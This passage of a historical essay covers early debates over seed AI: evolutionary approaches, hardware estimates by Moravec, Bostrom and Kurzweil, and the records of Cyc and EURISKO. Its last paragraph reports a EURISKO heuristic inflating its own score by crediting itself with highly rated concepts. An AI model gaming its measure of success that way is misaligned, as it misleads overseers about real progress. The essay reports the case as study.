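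A year later Sandberg told Leitl that evolutionary algorithms were excellent for specialised modules but poor for ill-defined problems. His own attempts suggested that evolving mutation rules was very hard, probably because a rule that suits one problem does not suit another. Leitl replied that researchers had never tested evolution fairly. They used tiny populations and few generations, fixed the mutation rule in advance, then complained that the method did not scale. "To use evolution to produce solutions, we must first learn to evolve," he wrote. He thought the first barrier might take several decades of hard work, but called this speculation. In the same message he asked Sandberg to describe the state of the art in evolving mutation rules, which was the central part of Leitl's own proposal.

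Leitl's objection therefore counts mainly against the claim that a small team could build self-improving AI. If he was right, Yudkowsky's programmers were using a method that would fail, and the method that might succeed was decades from working. Leitl did not dispute that an AI could improve itself rapidly. He had warned in 1999 that positive feedback would make AI very dangerous to build, and in October 2000 he repeated that people should approach a self-enhancing system with great care. But he did not expect the danger to come from Yudkowsky, writing that "he's below my radar screen" until he had far more hardware and used it to breed an intelligence.

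But evolving an AI might make rapid improvement less likely. An AI as tangled as Thompson's circuit could understand its own workings no better than people understand the brain's. One of Leitl's opponents warned him against a "fetishism of low-level evolutionary processes" and expected the fast gains to come from an AI with a coherent high-level structure. Sullivan imagined an evolved AI complaining that its makers had left it as badly organised as they were and unable even to make backups. Leitl answered that people were "too stupid to make a clean design", probably because of some inherent limit. Sullivan agreed that this was true "at the moment", but wanted to know much more about the human brain before calling it permanent.

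### How a program would recognise an improvement

Gingell had a different objection, which he first raised in September 1999. He thought that anyone who had written a program able to understand and improve itself in an open-ended way had already solved the interesting part of the problem. "Precisely," Yudkowsky replied. "That is, in a nutshell, the entire problem of seed AI." A seed AI was appealing because people would have to write only the beginning of a mind. If writing the beginning is most of the difficulty, as both men seemed to agree, self-improvement saves a small team much less work than it first appears to.

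In May 2000 Gingell, who had only skimmed CaTAI 2.0a, called it a significant improvement but thought Yudkowsky still expected too much of the initial program. Gingell would have begun with the equivalent of a "burbling infant", a learning system connected to raw camera images and to limbs it did not yet know how to control. It would discover that objects persist, that causes have effects and that some of the moving things it saw were its own limbs. He wrote that once a machine could do this, rewriting its source code would be "a historical footnote".

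Hal Finney questioned the codic cortex, the AI's proposed sense for code. It reminded him of animals that instinctively improve a coffee maker, without ever having tasted coffee, in novels by Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle. He found the animals implausible because improving a device requires knowing what it is for. He asked whether the codic cortex would be any more than an optimising compiler, a program that translates code into a faster form without changing what it does.

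Fabulich answered that the rest of the AI would supply the purpose. He quoted CaTAI's argument that human intelligence consists of more than a hundred distinct brain areas working together. An AI built this way could measure how well one module did its limited job and improve that module, instead of facing the vague task of making itself more intelligent. When Fabulich added that the codic cortex would write code to specifications from the other modules, Gingell said this sounded like a compiler.

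Four days after Finney's question, Yudkowsky (2000) contradicted his defender's explanation in *What is a codic cortex?*: "A codic cortex doesn't write code. It sees code." A human programmer reads line by line and loses track of what the lines do together. The codic cortex might run each line on a hundred well-chosen inputs and a thousand random ones to work out what it did. It would detect, for example, that a line used a memory address without checking that the address was valid. Other parts of the mind would form concepts from such features and decide what to change. Yudkowsky wrote that the module would be helpless on its own.

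This answered Finney's question about what the module was for, but Gingell had asked a harder question that day about how a program could tell, without outside feedback, which of the possible changes to itself were improvements. The modular design helps where a module has a clear test, such as sorting a list faster. It helps less when the AI changes the part that judges the tests, or when every module does better on its own test but the whole mind does worse. Yudkowsky had left those judgements to a larger system that did not exist.

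The objection applies to rapid improvement as well as to the small-team claim. Fabulich accepted that self-improvement could take off only from a rich system that people had first coded by hand. He told Finney that he sometimes wondered whether Yudkowsky's idea was just that "once we hand code an AI, transhuman AI will be the easy part", and added that even this could be strongly doubted.

### One principle or a heap of parts

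Gingell and Fabulich also disagreed about whether intelligence has one underlying principle. Gingell noted that a heart is a pump and an eye is a camera, and asked why a brain could not be a complicated biological version of something simpler. He gave the example of a machine that is given the strings ab, aab, abb, aaabbb and abbb and must work out which set they come from. The natural answer is one or more a's followed by one or more b's. "Any string" also fits but admits far too much, while a list of the five strings has to grow with every new example. Gingell wanted the shortest description that covers the examples and admits little else, which is a form of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. He believed that some general algorithm could find such descriptions in any kind of data.

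Fabulich considered the mind a collection of rules that evolution had kept because they helped human ancestors reproduce. He argued that learning without feedback was like looking for the highest point in a landscape without being able to measure height. He said people had Occam's razor only because evolution had given it to them, and that programmers would therefore have to put it into a machine by hand, at least at first.

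Gingell could have accepted this, because a learning program with one hand-coded preference for simplicity is close to what he was proposing and very different from a hand-coded mind. But he had no such algorithm for anything as rich as camera images, and five short strings were no evidence that one existed. Fabulich's other argument was weaker still, because it gave only a reason to hope that hand-coding works. Fabulich wrote that pure learning would need "millions of years and plenty of trials", so anyone who wanted AI before nanotechnology had to build it Yudkowsky's way.

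The dispute affected how large a team would be needed. If the mind rests on one principle, a few people might find it and write a short program, although Gingell warned that those who coded behaviours without understanding the principle would end up with an "undebuggable heap". If there is no such principle, the work grows with the number of parts. Yudkowsky took the second view. In his 1999 reply to Gingell, he wrote of the mind's "humongous complexity" and denied being under any delusion that a transhuman AI would be small. He also complained that academic researchers confined themselves to systems a small team could implement in a year. A year later he decided that a private team might build the seed AI, which meant he had to rely on self-improvement for much of the work.

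### A lifetime of experience

The next long argument began in April 2001 with *Contextualizing seed-AI proposals* (Fehlinger, 2001). Jim Fehlinger, a self-described amateur who had been reading neuroscience, cited the neurobiologist Walter Freeman, who held that the brain draws on a whole lifetime's experience at every moment. He also cited Gerald Edelman and Giulio Tononi, who argued that a signal from outside carries little meaning in itself and mainly sets off activity that earlier experience has shaped. A Chinese character makes the same pattern on anyone's retina but means something only to a person who has learned to read it. Fehlinger concluded that words and logical formulas are a shorthand between people with similar bodies and histories, and that nobody could build a mind out of them.

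Fehlinger could not tell whether Yudkowsky accepted or rejected the older approach to AI in CaTAI. In some passages Yudkowsky attacked older programs for treating a label such as "light-bulb" as if it were a concept, but in others he described features of the mind that a programmer could write. Fehlinger thought Yudkowsky knew the old approach was in trouble but could not give it up, because a self-improving AI needed source code for its codic cortex to read. "What if there *is* no 'neural source code'?" Fehlinger asked.

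Any AI on a computer has code at some level, but reading it may not reveal much. The program that runs a neural network can be short and clear, while everything the network has learned is in thousands of numbers that nobody can interpret. Yudkowsky's CaTAI described neural networks as hard to understand or modify. In it, he said he believed in an ideal material for thought that both programmers and the AI could manipulate. He had not shown that it existed, though both his method of building a mind and his case for rapid improvement relied on it.

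Yudkowsky's first response was impatient. He recognised "the old debate about symbols, representational power, and so on", and wrote, "I'm well out of it." He then described a mind as layered: code supports the senses, the senses support concepts, and structures of concepts make up thoughts. He explained that when a person hears "green hotdog", the two concepts combine to produce a picture in the visual cortex, which holds much of the meaning. Older AI programs had only the words. He therefore refused to call his design either symbolic or connectionist (made of simple units that resemble neurons).

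Fehlinger replied that the debate was far from settled and that a serious AI researcher couldn't stay out of it. He found the layers "too static" and warned Yudkowsky that his longing for the Singularity might distort his judgement. Yudkowsky agreed that the debate was unsettled, but he had read the main contributions at about fifteen and thought both sides were asking one small part of the mind to explain the rest. He expected intelligence to need "lots and lots of major tricks". If it needed another layer, he wrote, "I'll deal with it!" His willingness to revise does him credit, but a design that can always take another layer is hard to prove wrong, and each extra layer would add work to a project meant to finish by 2010.

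The Australian writer Damien Broderick said Fehlinger had expressed a central problem he had sensed in Yudkowsky's outlines. In his doctoral work, Broderick had favoured Hopfield networks, in which a memory is a stable state that the network settles into, and he asked how anyone could imitate this with ordinary computer components. Broderick had not specified whether he meant memory of past events or the role of experience in forming concepts, and Yudkowsky could not tell which he meant.

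Yudkowsky also doubted that a Hopfield network could form an image of something new, such as a triangular light bulb. Sandberg, who knew these networks from his own research, agreed that a single one was rather boring but thought that several linked together might be able to do it. He suspected that old philosophical habits were making the issue look harder than it was. The solution he had in mind was a set of networks that learn, unlike Yudkowsky's hand-coded modules, but he did not say that a mind needs a lifetime of experience.

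The best counterexample came from Finney, who noted that newborn colts run with the herd within hours and concluded that inborn structure does more than experience. He added that people trapped in paralysed bodies have still acquired language, which suggested that a machine could learn about the world by being told. Fehlinger answered that experience should include the evolutionary history stored in the genes, and that intelligence probably requires a body. His first reply gave up much of the argument that a mind depends on the experience of a single lifetime. The part that remained concerned labour, since somebody would have to write, or some process would have to supply, whatever evolution had put into the colt.

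Fehlinger's objection therefore applies to the small-team claim and to speed, since a machine that must learn from the physical world cannot make events there happen faster. He said that a sufficiently large computer might one day simulate the brain's many levels of activity, so he was not arguing that machine intelligence is impossible.

In May 2001 he turned the same argument against Leitl. He considered Thompson's circuits too static to be a basis for AI, because an evolved chip stops changing once engineers put it to use, while living nerve tissue keeps changing. Leitl replied that a chip can change its connections in nanoseconds, while the brain needs minutes or hours. He said engineers left their chips fixed because they did not understand circuits that keep rewiring themselves. Leitl blamed the poor design of current chips and the limited imagination of designers, and expected both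 to improve over two or three decades.

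## Estimates of computing power

Leitl wanted better chips because he thought AI would need far more computing power than anyone had. Writers who estimated how much it would need usually compared computers with the brain. They gave their estimates in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is a basic step such as adding two numbers.

### From the retina to the brain

The best-known estimate came from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Researchers understood what it did and had written robot-vision programs that did something similar. It detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina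 therefore takes

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put its power at 100 million MIPS.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine each one, so at chess Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer of about 3 million MIPS. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov used his brain for chess with an efficiency of 1/30. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and 1/3,000 would have sounded just as plausible if the estimate for the brain had been 100 times higher.

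Moravec's scaling from retina to brain was also doubtful. He had earlier scaled by number of neurons instead of by size, and in *Robot Predictions Evolution* he recalled getting only 10 million MIPS. Sandberg, in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), also compared neuron counts and found that the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS might be ten or a hundred times too small, but his own numbers imply that it was too large by the same factor. His better objection was that the retina, a flat and highly optimised structure, may be a poor guide to the dense three-dimensional network of the cortex.

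Moravec answered that evolution can produce two small neurons or one big one with the same resources, so volume is the safer measure. He admitted that the retina is not typical but thought this could make his estimate either too high or too low. The retina may have evolved to fit more computation into its tissue because it has to be thin and transparent, or better solutions may have evolved in tissue without that constraint.

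### Counting connections

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a different method. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, multiplied the number of neurons by the number of synapses (connections) on each, the rate at which signals cross them and the information in each signal:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals a second × 5 bits ≈ 10¹⁷ operations a second.

Bostrom's upper limit for the computing power needed to imitate a human brain was 100 billion MIPS, a thousand times Moravec's figure, which he took as the lower limit. He thought less than the upper limit might be enough because large groups of neurons often have to fire together to overcome the brain's background noise, and a program might imitate the group without simulating each neuron.

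The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought a similar estimate to a wide public in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He had already published it in a magazine column, *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* (Kurzweil, 1992), which multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 20 million billion calculations a second, or 20 billion MIPS. He expected a personal computer built for neural networks to reach this speed in 2012. In *One Half an Argument*, a later reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier on Edge, he gave 2020 as the date for $1,000 worth of hardware. His figure for the brain was still the same in *The Singularity*, also on Edge.

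Sandberg counted links between cortical columns of about 100 cells each. With 100 million columns, each linked to 1% of the others and sending 100 signals a second, he got 10 billion MIPS. Moravec didn't think such counts measured computation, since "it is the final computation that matters". Counting every transistor that switches in a pocket calculator would likewise greatly overstate the work of adding two numbers.

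| Estimate | Method | MIPS to match a brain | Hardware expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, earlier | Retina, scaled by number of neurons | 10 million | $10,000 computer, about 2020 or 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 100 million | Home computers before 2030 |
| Sandberg, 1998 | Links between cortical columns | 10 billion | No date |
| Kurzweil | Neurons × connections × rate | 20 billion | $1,000 of hardware by 2020 |
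| Bostrom, upper limit | Neurons × synapses × rate × bits | 100 billion | Best supercomputers, 2015 to 2024 |

### Twenty-five years of doublings

The highest of these estimates is 10,000 times the lowest, but because computing power was doubling every year or two, the dates they imply differ much less. Moravec wrote in *Rise of the Robots* that high-end desktop machines had lately reached 1,000 MIPS. They would have to become 100,000 times faster to reach 100 million MIPS, which takes about 17 doublings. At 18 months each, that would take 25 years, to about 2025. If computing power doubled every 12 months, which Moravec and Bostrom both thought was the recent pace, the wait would be 17 years. Bostrom's upper limit would take ten more doublings, or another 15 years at the slower pace.

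Moravec answered people who expected the doublings to stop by pointing out that experienced engineers had published many articles in the mid-1970s warning that chips were near their limits, and that progress then sped up. Bostrom was more cautious and trusted Moore's law for only about fifteen years. In April 2001 a member of SL4 wrote that the rate at which processors could fetch data from memory was growing only a tenth as fast as their speed. A program that reads from all over a very large memory, as a mind presumably would, therefore speeds up by less than a factor of two each time MIPS double.

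By the same projection, a good desktop computer would reach about 100,000 MIPS in 2010, the year of Yudkowsky's deadline. That was a thousandth of Moravec's estimate for a brain. Webmind's target date of mid-2002 allowed for at most one doubling of computing power, and its engine already had trouble with speed and memory. Anyone who promised general intelligence within a few years therefore had to assume either code far more efficient than the brain or a large network of machines.

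A supercomputer would close the gap sooner, and Bostrom expected the best ones to reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008. But he also reported that the US Department of Energy was paying $85 million for a machine with a tenth of that power. That price was most of the $100 million budget at which Yudkowsky, in his *Plan*, began to be confident of success. Moravec doubted that anyone would tie up such a machine to make one "ersatz-human" when humans were cheap and plentiful.

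There was some reason to hope for very efficient code. Moravec himself put a person's ability to carry out a computer's instructions at less than a millionth of a MIPS, so a cheap calculator easily beats a brain at arithmetic. People are much better at seeing and walking, which evolution prepared them for. Yudkowsky argued for the codic cortex because he thought programming was more like arithmetic in this respect. If so, a program might need much less computing power than a brain has to write code well. Vinge had written in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that it was "probably foolish" to expect human-level AI before hardware was as powerful as a brain. This was a sensible rule of thumb, but the estimates did not establish the minimum computing power that AI would need.

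### A hundred brains or a tenth of one

In September 1998 Yudkowsky wrote that creating a seed AI might take a hundred times the raw computing power of a brain, or only a tenth.

For the high figure, he supposed that programmers would clumsily imitate a mind without knowing how genes and neurons produce one. The resulting AI might take up a tenth of the Internet in twenty years' time and still run very slowly. But if it then learned to write code as efficient as the brain's, it would need only 1% of its hardware to maintain its existing intelligence and could use the other 99% to go further. For the low figure, he supposed that programmers would write better code than evolution had. The AI would reach human ability on modest hardware, but it might stay at that level through two or three more doublings because it would have no spare power and no better ideas about efficiency than its makers.

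A seed AI that people could build soon would therefore be the most likely to stall, while one that improved itself explosively would need much more powerful computers than were then available. The two figures differ by a factor of 1,000, or about 15 years of progress if computing power doubles every 18 months. Yudkowsky was right to leave the range so wide, but nobody could derive a date from it.

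Eleven days later, Yudkowsky gave more definite estimates. He thought that with a brain's worth of computing power and a Manhattan Project, he could have an AI with greater-than-human scientific ability within five years. With substantially less power, he would need ten years and a large part of the Internet. He did not derive either number. In February 1999 he gave dates by type of hardware: 2020 at the earliest for a seed AI on one supercomputer, 2010 on a Beowulf cluster (ordinary computers linked together), and immediately on an Internet that worked as a single parallel machine, "if we had the software".

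Readers sometimes took Yudkowsky's numbers more seriously than he did. In August 2001 Charles Hixson cited 32 processors running at 2 GHz as the minimum for a seed AI, and calculated that about $10,000 would soon buy twice that. Yudkowsky replied that he had pulled the number "out of thin air" as an example of hardware on which development might start. At one instruction per cycle, those processors would provide 64,000 MIPS, less than a thousandth of Moravec's estimate for the human brain. Yudkowsky thought any profitable business could have bought enough hardware to begin, probably since 1995, if its programmers had known what they were doing. Otherwise, he thought, they would probably need more computing power than a human brain has. He added that if the whole Moon were a computer, he or Leitl could use brute-force evolution to produce a mind on it within a week.

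Treating knowledge as a substitute for hardware is reasonable, and it explains how a small team could hope to succeed on cheap machines. It also means the team's chances depended almost entirely on whether Yudkowsky's theory of the mind was right, and no estimate of computing power could help anyone judge that.

### The Internet as a computer

Yudkowsky also relied on the second way around the shortage, a large network. In May 2001 he wrote that the Internet already had enough computing power for "transhumanity". James Rogers, another member of the list, was baffled that so many knowledgeable people accepted this. Rogers (2001) objected in *AI over the Internet* that slow links between computers made the Internet useless for essentially every plausible AI design.

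A message might take a tenth of a second to cross the Internet, and in that time a 1,000-MIPS computer executes 100 million instructions. The delay hardly matters in codebreaking, where each machine can search its own share of the possible keys for hours, but it severely slows a program whose parts must constantly exchange data. Rogers thought an AI running on a well-designed cluster in a basement would outperform one spread over the Internet by any useful measure.

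Moravec had met the same difficulty inside a single machine. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. The processors spent so long exchanging data that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 MIPS from his desktop workstation.

Yudkowsky agreed that he would not want to develop an AI on the Internet. He would start it on a tightly linked cluster, and once it was mature it would rewrite itself to suit the Internet. Finney suggested that the AI might need the Internet's computing power to become superhuman, but have to be superhuman already to use it. Yudkowsky thought this unlikely because software was probably the main constraint. He estimated that an AI able to take off with the Internet's help would be only a few months from taking off on the hardware used to develop it. That is true only if software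 improves enormously in those few months, so his answer to the hardware problem relied on the rapid improvement that Hanson had asked him to justify.

### "A lot of very fast insects"

In comments he wrote for Hanson on Vinge's idea in 1998, Alexander Chislenko stated the main objection to all such projections. If people can model a small insect's intelligence now and will have a million times more speed and memory in forty years, he wrote, "all we'll get is a lot of very fast insects." He argued that anything better would require better design methods, which slow humans would have to invent or computers would have to evolve.

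Chislenko's million is also the ratio between Moravec's figures for a human brain and a housefly. Moravec rated a 100-MIPS robot as the mental equal of a housefly and put the human brain at 100 million MIPS. Computing power is a poor measure of intelligence, since it would make a million flies equal to one person. Kurzweil did not dispute this. He had written in 1992 that speed and memory would not automatically produce human-level intelligence, and he expected the software about ten years after the hardware.

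Moravec still thought hardware determined how fast AI progressed. From 1960 to 1990, he argued, the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS, because budgets shrank as fast as computers got cheaper. Once that power began to rise, machines learned to read text, recognise speech and drive across country. Hanson replied that Moravec had picked fields that other researchers avoided because they depended on speed. Those researchers had chosen problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew, and faster machines gave no particular reason to expect progress there. Moravec answered that unconscious human intuition needs both enormous speed and enormous knowledge, thereby conceding that speed alone would not be enough.

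In October 2000 Broderick suggested to Leitl that AI might come from brute-force increases in hardware power after all. Leitl answered that there were two bottlenecks: hardware with enough speed and memory, and a way to "program" it to act intelligently. He thought it was a mistake to treat them separately because each limited the other, as a method of programming works well only on hardware arranged to suit it. He proposed using existing machines to search for a method, with neuroscience and artificial life as guides, and only then looking for the best combination of method and machine.

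Leitl sketched a suitable computer, with 1,000 signal-processing chips wired in a cubic lattice. It would hold about a billion one-byte cells, each updating perhaps 100 times a second according to the state of its neighbours. Moravec put the brain's memory at 100 trillion bytes, 100,000 times as much, and Leitl himself thought that breeding a superintelligence would take far more than his lattice. If he was right about the kind of computer needed, MIPS were a poor guide to progress, since a fast computer with the wrong architecture might be little use.

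Bostrom was more hopeful. In his own comment on Vinge, he wrote that with adequate hardware, methods such as neural networks and evolutionary algorithms might succeed in as little as a few years, though he called this an intuition and said there was no way to be sure. In his paper, he cited experimenters who rerouted visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains and found that it became sensitive to visual features. He inferred that the cortex starts out as a general-purpose learner and that programmers might need to copy only a few learning rules and a simple initial structure. He made "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough by 2012.

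Bostrom's route was to copy the brain's way of learning, so it offered little support to a team that meant to design a mind by hand, although more hardware would let researchers test more ideas. Moravec doubted that a very small team could succeed by any route. He imagined a budget that gave 1,000 researchers an ordinary computer each. Assuming that the cost of computing halved every year, he calculated that their machines would match a brain in year 20. If the money went to the ten best researchers, each with $10 million a year for a supercomputer, they would have the hardware by year 14. He thought they would still fail to produce an AI by then, because ten people could not get through enough trial and error.

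## The record of Cyc and EURISKO

A real team, larger than the ten people Moravec imagined, had been working on general intelligence since 1984. Douglas Lenat and his colleagues in Austin, Texas, were writing common-sense knowledge, the everyday facts people take for granted, into a program called Cyc. By 2000 it was the biggest attempt yet to give a machine general knowledge by hand. Lenat had earlier written EURISKO, which revised its own rules of thumb and was probably the closest thing to a seed AI that anyone had run. Both sides in the argument over seed AI cited Lenat but drew opposite lessons from his career.

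### Facts too obvious to print

Lenat thought AI programs failed outside their specialities because they lacked common sense. *Birth of a Thinking Machine* (Hiltzik, 2001), a Los Angeles Times report, gave the example of a medical program that is asked what ails a rusting car and answers "measles". Reference books are little help because they leave out facts as obvious as that people must be awake to eat, or that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter while half a table is not a table.

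Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, explained why he had not started with a program that learned facts by reading, even though it would have saved a great deal of manual entry. People who read "The box is in the pen" take the pen to be an enclosure because they know that a box does not fit inside a writing pen. A program needs a vast number of facts like this before it can read well enough to collect more. Lenat thought machine learning had the same problem, since one learns things that are close to what one already knows. He therefore planned to enter about a million assertions by hand, after which the program could gather further knowledge for itself.

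Cyc's staff wrote each assertion in a formal language derived from logic and placed it in one or more contexts, each with its own assumptions. "Dracula is a vampire" belongs to a fictional context and "Vampires don't exist" to the real world, so the two do not clash. An assertion holds by default within its context but allows exceptions. The program's inference engine combines assertions to reach new conclusions. If some assertions support a conclusion and others oppose it, the engine compares the arguments. Lenat originally gave every assertion a numerical certainty but dropped this because nobody knew the true figures and dozens of people were making them up.

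Suppose someone asks whether Anna, a surgeon, is also a mason. Cyc contained the assertions that surgeons are doctors and that masons are builders, along with a general rule that few people practise two professions unless one is a kind of the other. The engine finds that neither profession is a kind of the other and concludes that Anna is probably not a mason. If Cyc also contained an assertion that Anna builds walls for a living, the engine would compare the arguments for and against. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations, and Lenat pointed out that this one rule and a thousand short assertions replaced a million rules about pairs.

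The 1985 article *CYC*, by Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, proposed to build the knowledge base "over the coming decade". Lenat expected Cyc to begin collecting knowledge from text in the mid-1990s. By November 1995 his staff had spent about 100 person-years entering about a million assertions, but he wrote only that the project was "moving toward the transition point" and that he had very high hopes for the next ten years.

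In 2001 staff at Cycorp, the company that by then owned Cyc, were still typing facts into the program. Cycorp planned a free version called OpenCyc, which would let the program learn from conversations with the public. It was due on 1 July 2001, but according to a message to the Extropians list, the company postponed it to late summer. It had still not appeared the following spring, when Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002) gave the release date as "sometime this year".

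Hiltzik reported that Cyc had used about 500 person-years and $50 million to reach 1.4 million assertions. That is 2,800 assertions per person-year, at about $36 each. Cycorp had a staff of 65, including about 20 philosophers. At Cyc's rate, the two full-time developers in Yudkowsky's *Plan* would need 250 years to match it. Yudkowsky did not intend to enter facts in this way, so the comparison counts against him only if, as Lenat thought, a mind needs a large amount of hand-entered knowledge before it can learn.

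American Heritage (2001) dismissed Cyc as a combined dictionary and encyclopedia that showed nothing about how people acquire or use knowledge, but it wrongly dated the start of the work to 1995. The error probably came from the founding of Cycorp, which Whitten (1996), in *Unofficial Cyc FAQ Version 2.0*, dated to January of that year. Lenat had begun the work in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium that American companies had set up to compete with Japan. The mistake would have made the project look much younger to some readers in 2001, and its slow progress more forgivable, than it was.

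### What outsiders found

Few independent experts had examined Cyc. The best-known visit was in 1994, when Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, spent two and a half hours with the system under the supervision of a Cyc engineer. Hiltzik, who misdated the visit to 1984, reported that Pratt was impressed by how well Cyc detected inconsistencies between databases. But when Pratt tried questions such as "Can people run?" and "How big is the Earth?", the system seemed to get stuck searching for the relevant facts. "Cyc didn't know what it knew," Pratt told Hiltzik. Cycorp's programmers later told Pratt they had fixed the fault.

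Hal Finney, who had read Pratt's report, described more of the gaps to the Extropians list in June 2001. According to Finney, Cyc contained the fact that bread is food but not that it isn't a drink, and had no rule that food and drink are normally distinct. It had the relative sizes of the planets but not their actual sizes. It could link lack of food to hunger and contained the fact that people die of starvation, but it had nothing to connect hunger with starvation. Most of the questions on the list Pratt had brought turned out to be far too hard to be worth asking.

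Cyc's designers could have filled the gap about bread with a general rule about food and drink, which would have worked just as the rule about professions did. But somebody had to notice that the rule was missing, and Finney's impression was that most facts in the database had few connections to others. He also observed that Cyc had only about three times as many assertions in 2001 as at the time of Pratt's visit, and he doubted that the increase would have made a qualitative difference. A few hours with an early version are enough to show that half a million rules had left gaps in knowledge that any small child has, but not to show how good Cyc had become by 2001.

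DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran a more systematic test. Its High-Performance Knowledge Bases project spent $34 million over three years to find out whether engineers could build large knowledge bases quickly by reusing existing ones. For an evaluation in June 1998, the organisers invented a crisis in which fighting between Saudi Arabia and Iran closes the Strait of Hormuz to shipping. Two teams built systems to answer an intelligence analyst's questions, such as what risks Iran would face in closing the strait. The company Teknowledge used the whole of Cyc. Its rival SAIC used only Cyc's most general concepts, along with various other knowledge bases.

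Each system answered seven batches of about 110 questions. The teams received the first batch months in advance. The organisers made the later questions from templates that could produce billions of variants, so nobody could prepare every answer beforehand. After their systems answered a new batch, the teams had four days to improve them and run the same batch again. The systems then answered fresh questions to test whether the improvements carried over. The organisers changed the scenario and repeated the cycle. Graders gave each answer 0 to 3 points on each of four criteria: correctness, explanation, sources, and how well the system had translated the question into formal language.

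On the familiar questions, Teknowledge got full marks for correctness on nearly 80% of those it answered and SAIC on nearly 70%. On the next three batches, both did so on roughly 60%, 70% and 60%. After the scenario changed, Teknowledge led by about ten percentage points, and it answered more questions throughout. Neither system did very well when judged by the worst of its four marks on each question, though Teknowledge was good or perfect about twice as often. Both teams improved between test and retest, and they kept most of the gain on fresh questions.

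This is fairly good evidence that engineers could extend a large knowledge base to a new subject in days. It doesn't support Cycorp's claim to Hiltzik that Cyc had outscored a dozen other systems combined in a Pentagon test in July 1998. If Cycorp meant this evaluation, it exaggerated, because Cyc had only one rival on the crisis questions, that rival used part of Cyc, and the gap between them was modest. In a separate test on finding ways around destroyed bridges and blocked tunnels, Teknowledge's system placed behind systems from the University of Southern California and George Mason University.

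The members of the Extropians list had only Hiltzik's version. Finney opened the discussion by saying he had been "a little skeptical about CYC" since reading Pratt, and expected OpenCyc to disappoint. Hanson replied that the Pentagon result, if the test was fair, was strong evidence that Cyc was much better than its competitors. He thought that if Cyc eventually succeeded, other AI researchers should have to explain why they had not helped to improve it. Finney answered that Cyc and its trainers had practised entering data and querying it for years, so doing this with 300 pages did not test common sense. Hanson wasn't sure, because organising a new subject might require common sense. He agreed that Cyc must still be far below Pratt's hopes, but thought it could be a remarkable achievement anyway.

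Both could be right, since the best system of its kind may still be far from general intelligence. Finney also thought it a bad sign that Cycorp had apparently not invited Pratt or another outsider back to see the improvements. People on the list would have learned much more from a repeat of Pratt's questions than from a contest against other unfinished systems.

### A program that rewrote its own rules

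EURISKO grew out of AM, the Automated Mathematician, which Lenat wrote for his doctorate. AM began with simple concepts about sets and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "look for extreme examples". It combined and modified the concepts and kept the ones that scored as interesting. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, described how it arrived at arithmetic, prime numbers and versions of some famous theorems and conjectures. After about 200 discoveries, the share of its ideas that were any good fell from 62.5% to under 10%. Lenat decided that heuristics for sets were poorly suited to the numbers AM had moved on to. When he added some new heuristics by hand, the share rose slightly.

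Lenat then set out to make a program that would find new heuristics itself, by treating a heuristic as one more kind of concept to vary and test. This proved much harder than he had expected. He reported in *EURISKO* (1983) that random changes to a good heuristic almost always produced a useless one. AM had succeeded because it altered short pieces of code in the programming language LISP, which is so close to mathematics that a small change to the code often produced a sensible new mathematical idea. This was not true of heuristics, so Lenat had to design a new language. It split each heuristic into dozens of labelled parts, or slots, so that a small change usually meant something. Gingell's animal with one gene for both legs illustrates the same principle, though in EURISKO a person supplied most of the good encoding.

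EURISKO became famous through Traveller, a naval war game set in space. Each player in its tournament designed a fleet within a budget of a trillion credits, choosing the armour, engines, fuel and weapons for up to about a hundred ships. Lenat gave the program 146 concepts from the game. It designed fleets, simulated battles and adjusted its estimates of what worked. The estimated worth of an energy gun, for example, started at 500 out of 1,000 and fell to 100 once EURISKO found that armour against it was cheap.

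After some 10,000 simulated battles, EURISKO had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and fitted with many small weapons. Most human players brought about twenty fast ships with one enormous gun each. In the first battle of the 1981 championship, EURISKO lost 50 ships and its opponent lost 19 of 20. Most opponents surrendered within minutes. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and announced the final version only about a week beforehand, but EURISKO won again, partly because some of its heuristics were general enough to work under the new rules. The organisers then said they would end the tournaments if Lenat entered and won a third time.

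Lenat divided the credit for the win "about 60/40% Lenat/Eurisko", and added that neither could have won alone. He left the program running each night, and in the morning he encouraged promising ideas and removed mistakes that would have wasted a great deal of time. A contributor to *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a later discussion on the forum LessWrong, argued that Lenat probably won the tournament himself, using EURISKO as a tool for tedious simulations. Lenat did not release the program's code, so nobody could check how much it had contributed. Even by his own estimate, the win was the joint work of a person and a program, in a game with fixed rules and quick, reliable scoring.

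EURISKO was less successful at improving itself. Lenat had stored the instructions that controlled it in a form it could edit, and he wrote that its attempts to change them "always resulted in bugs". Johnson reported that it did make some parts of itself more efficient after Lenat gave it concepts about LISP. But some new heuristics did little except trigger themselves repeatedly. Another heuristic's score kept rising, which suggested a valuable discovery, until Lenat found that it looked for highly rated concepts and added its own name as their creator. This was a small example of Gingell's difficulty, because a change to the program raised its measure of improvement without improving anything.

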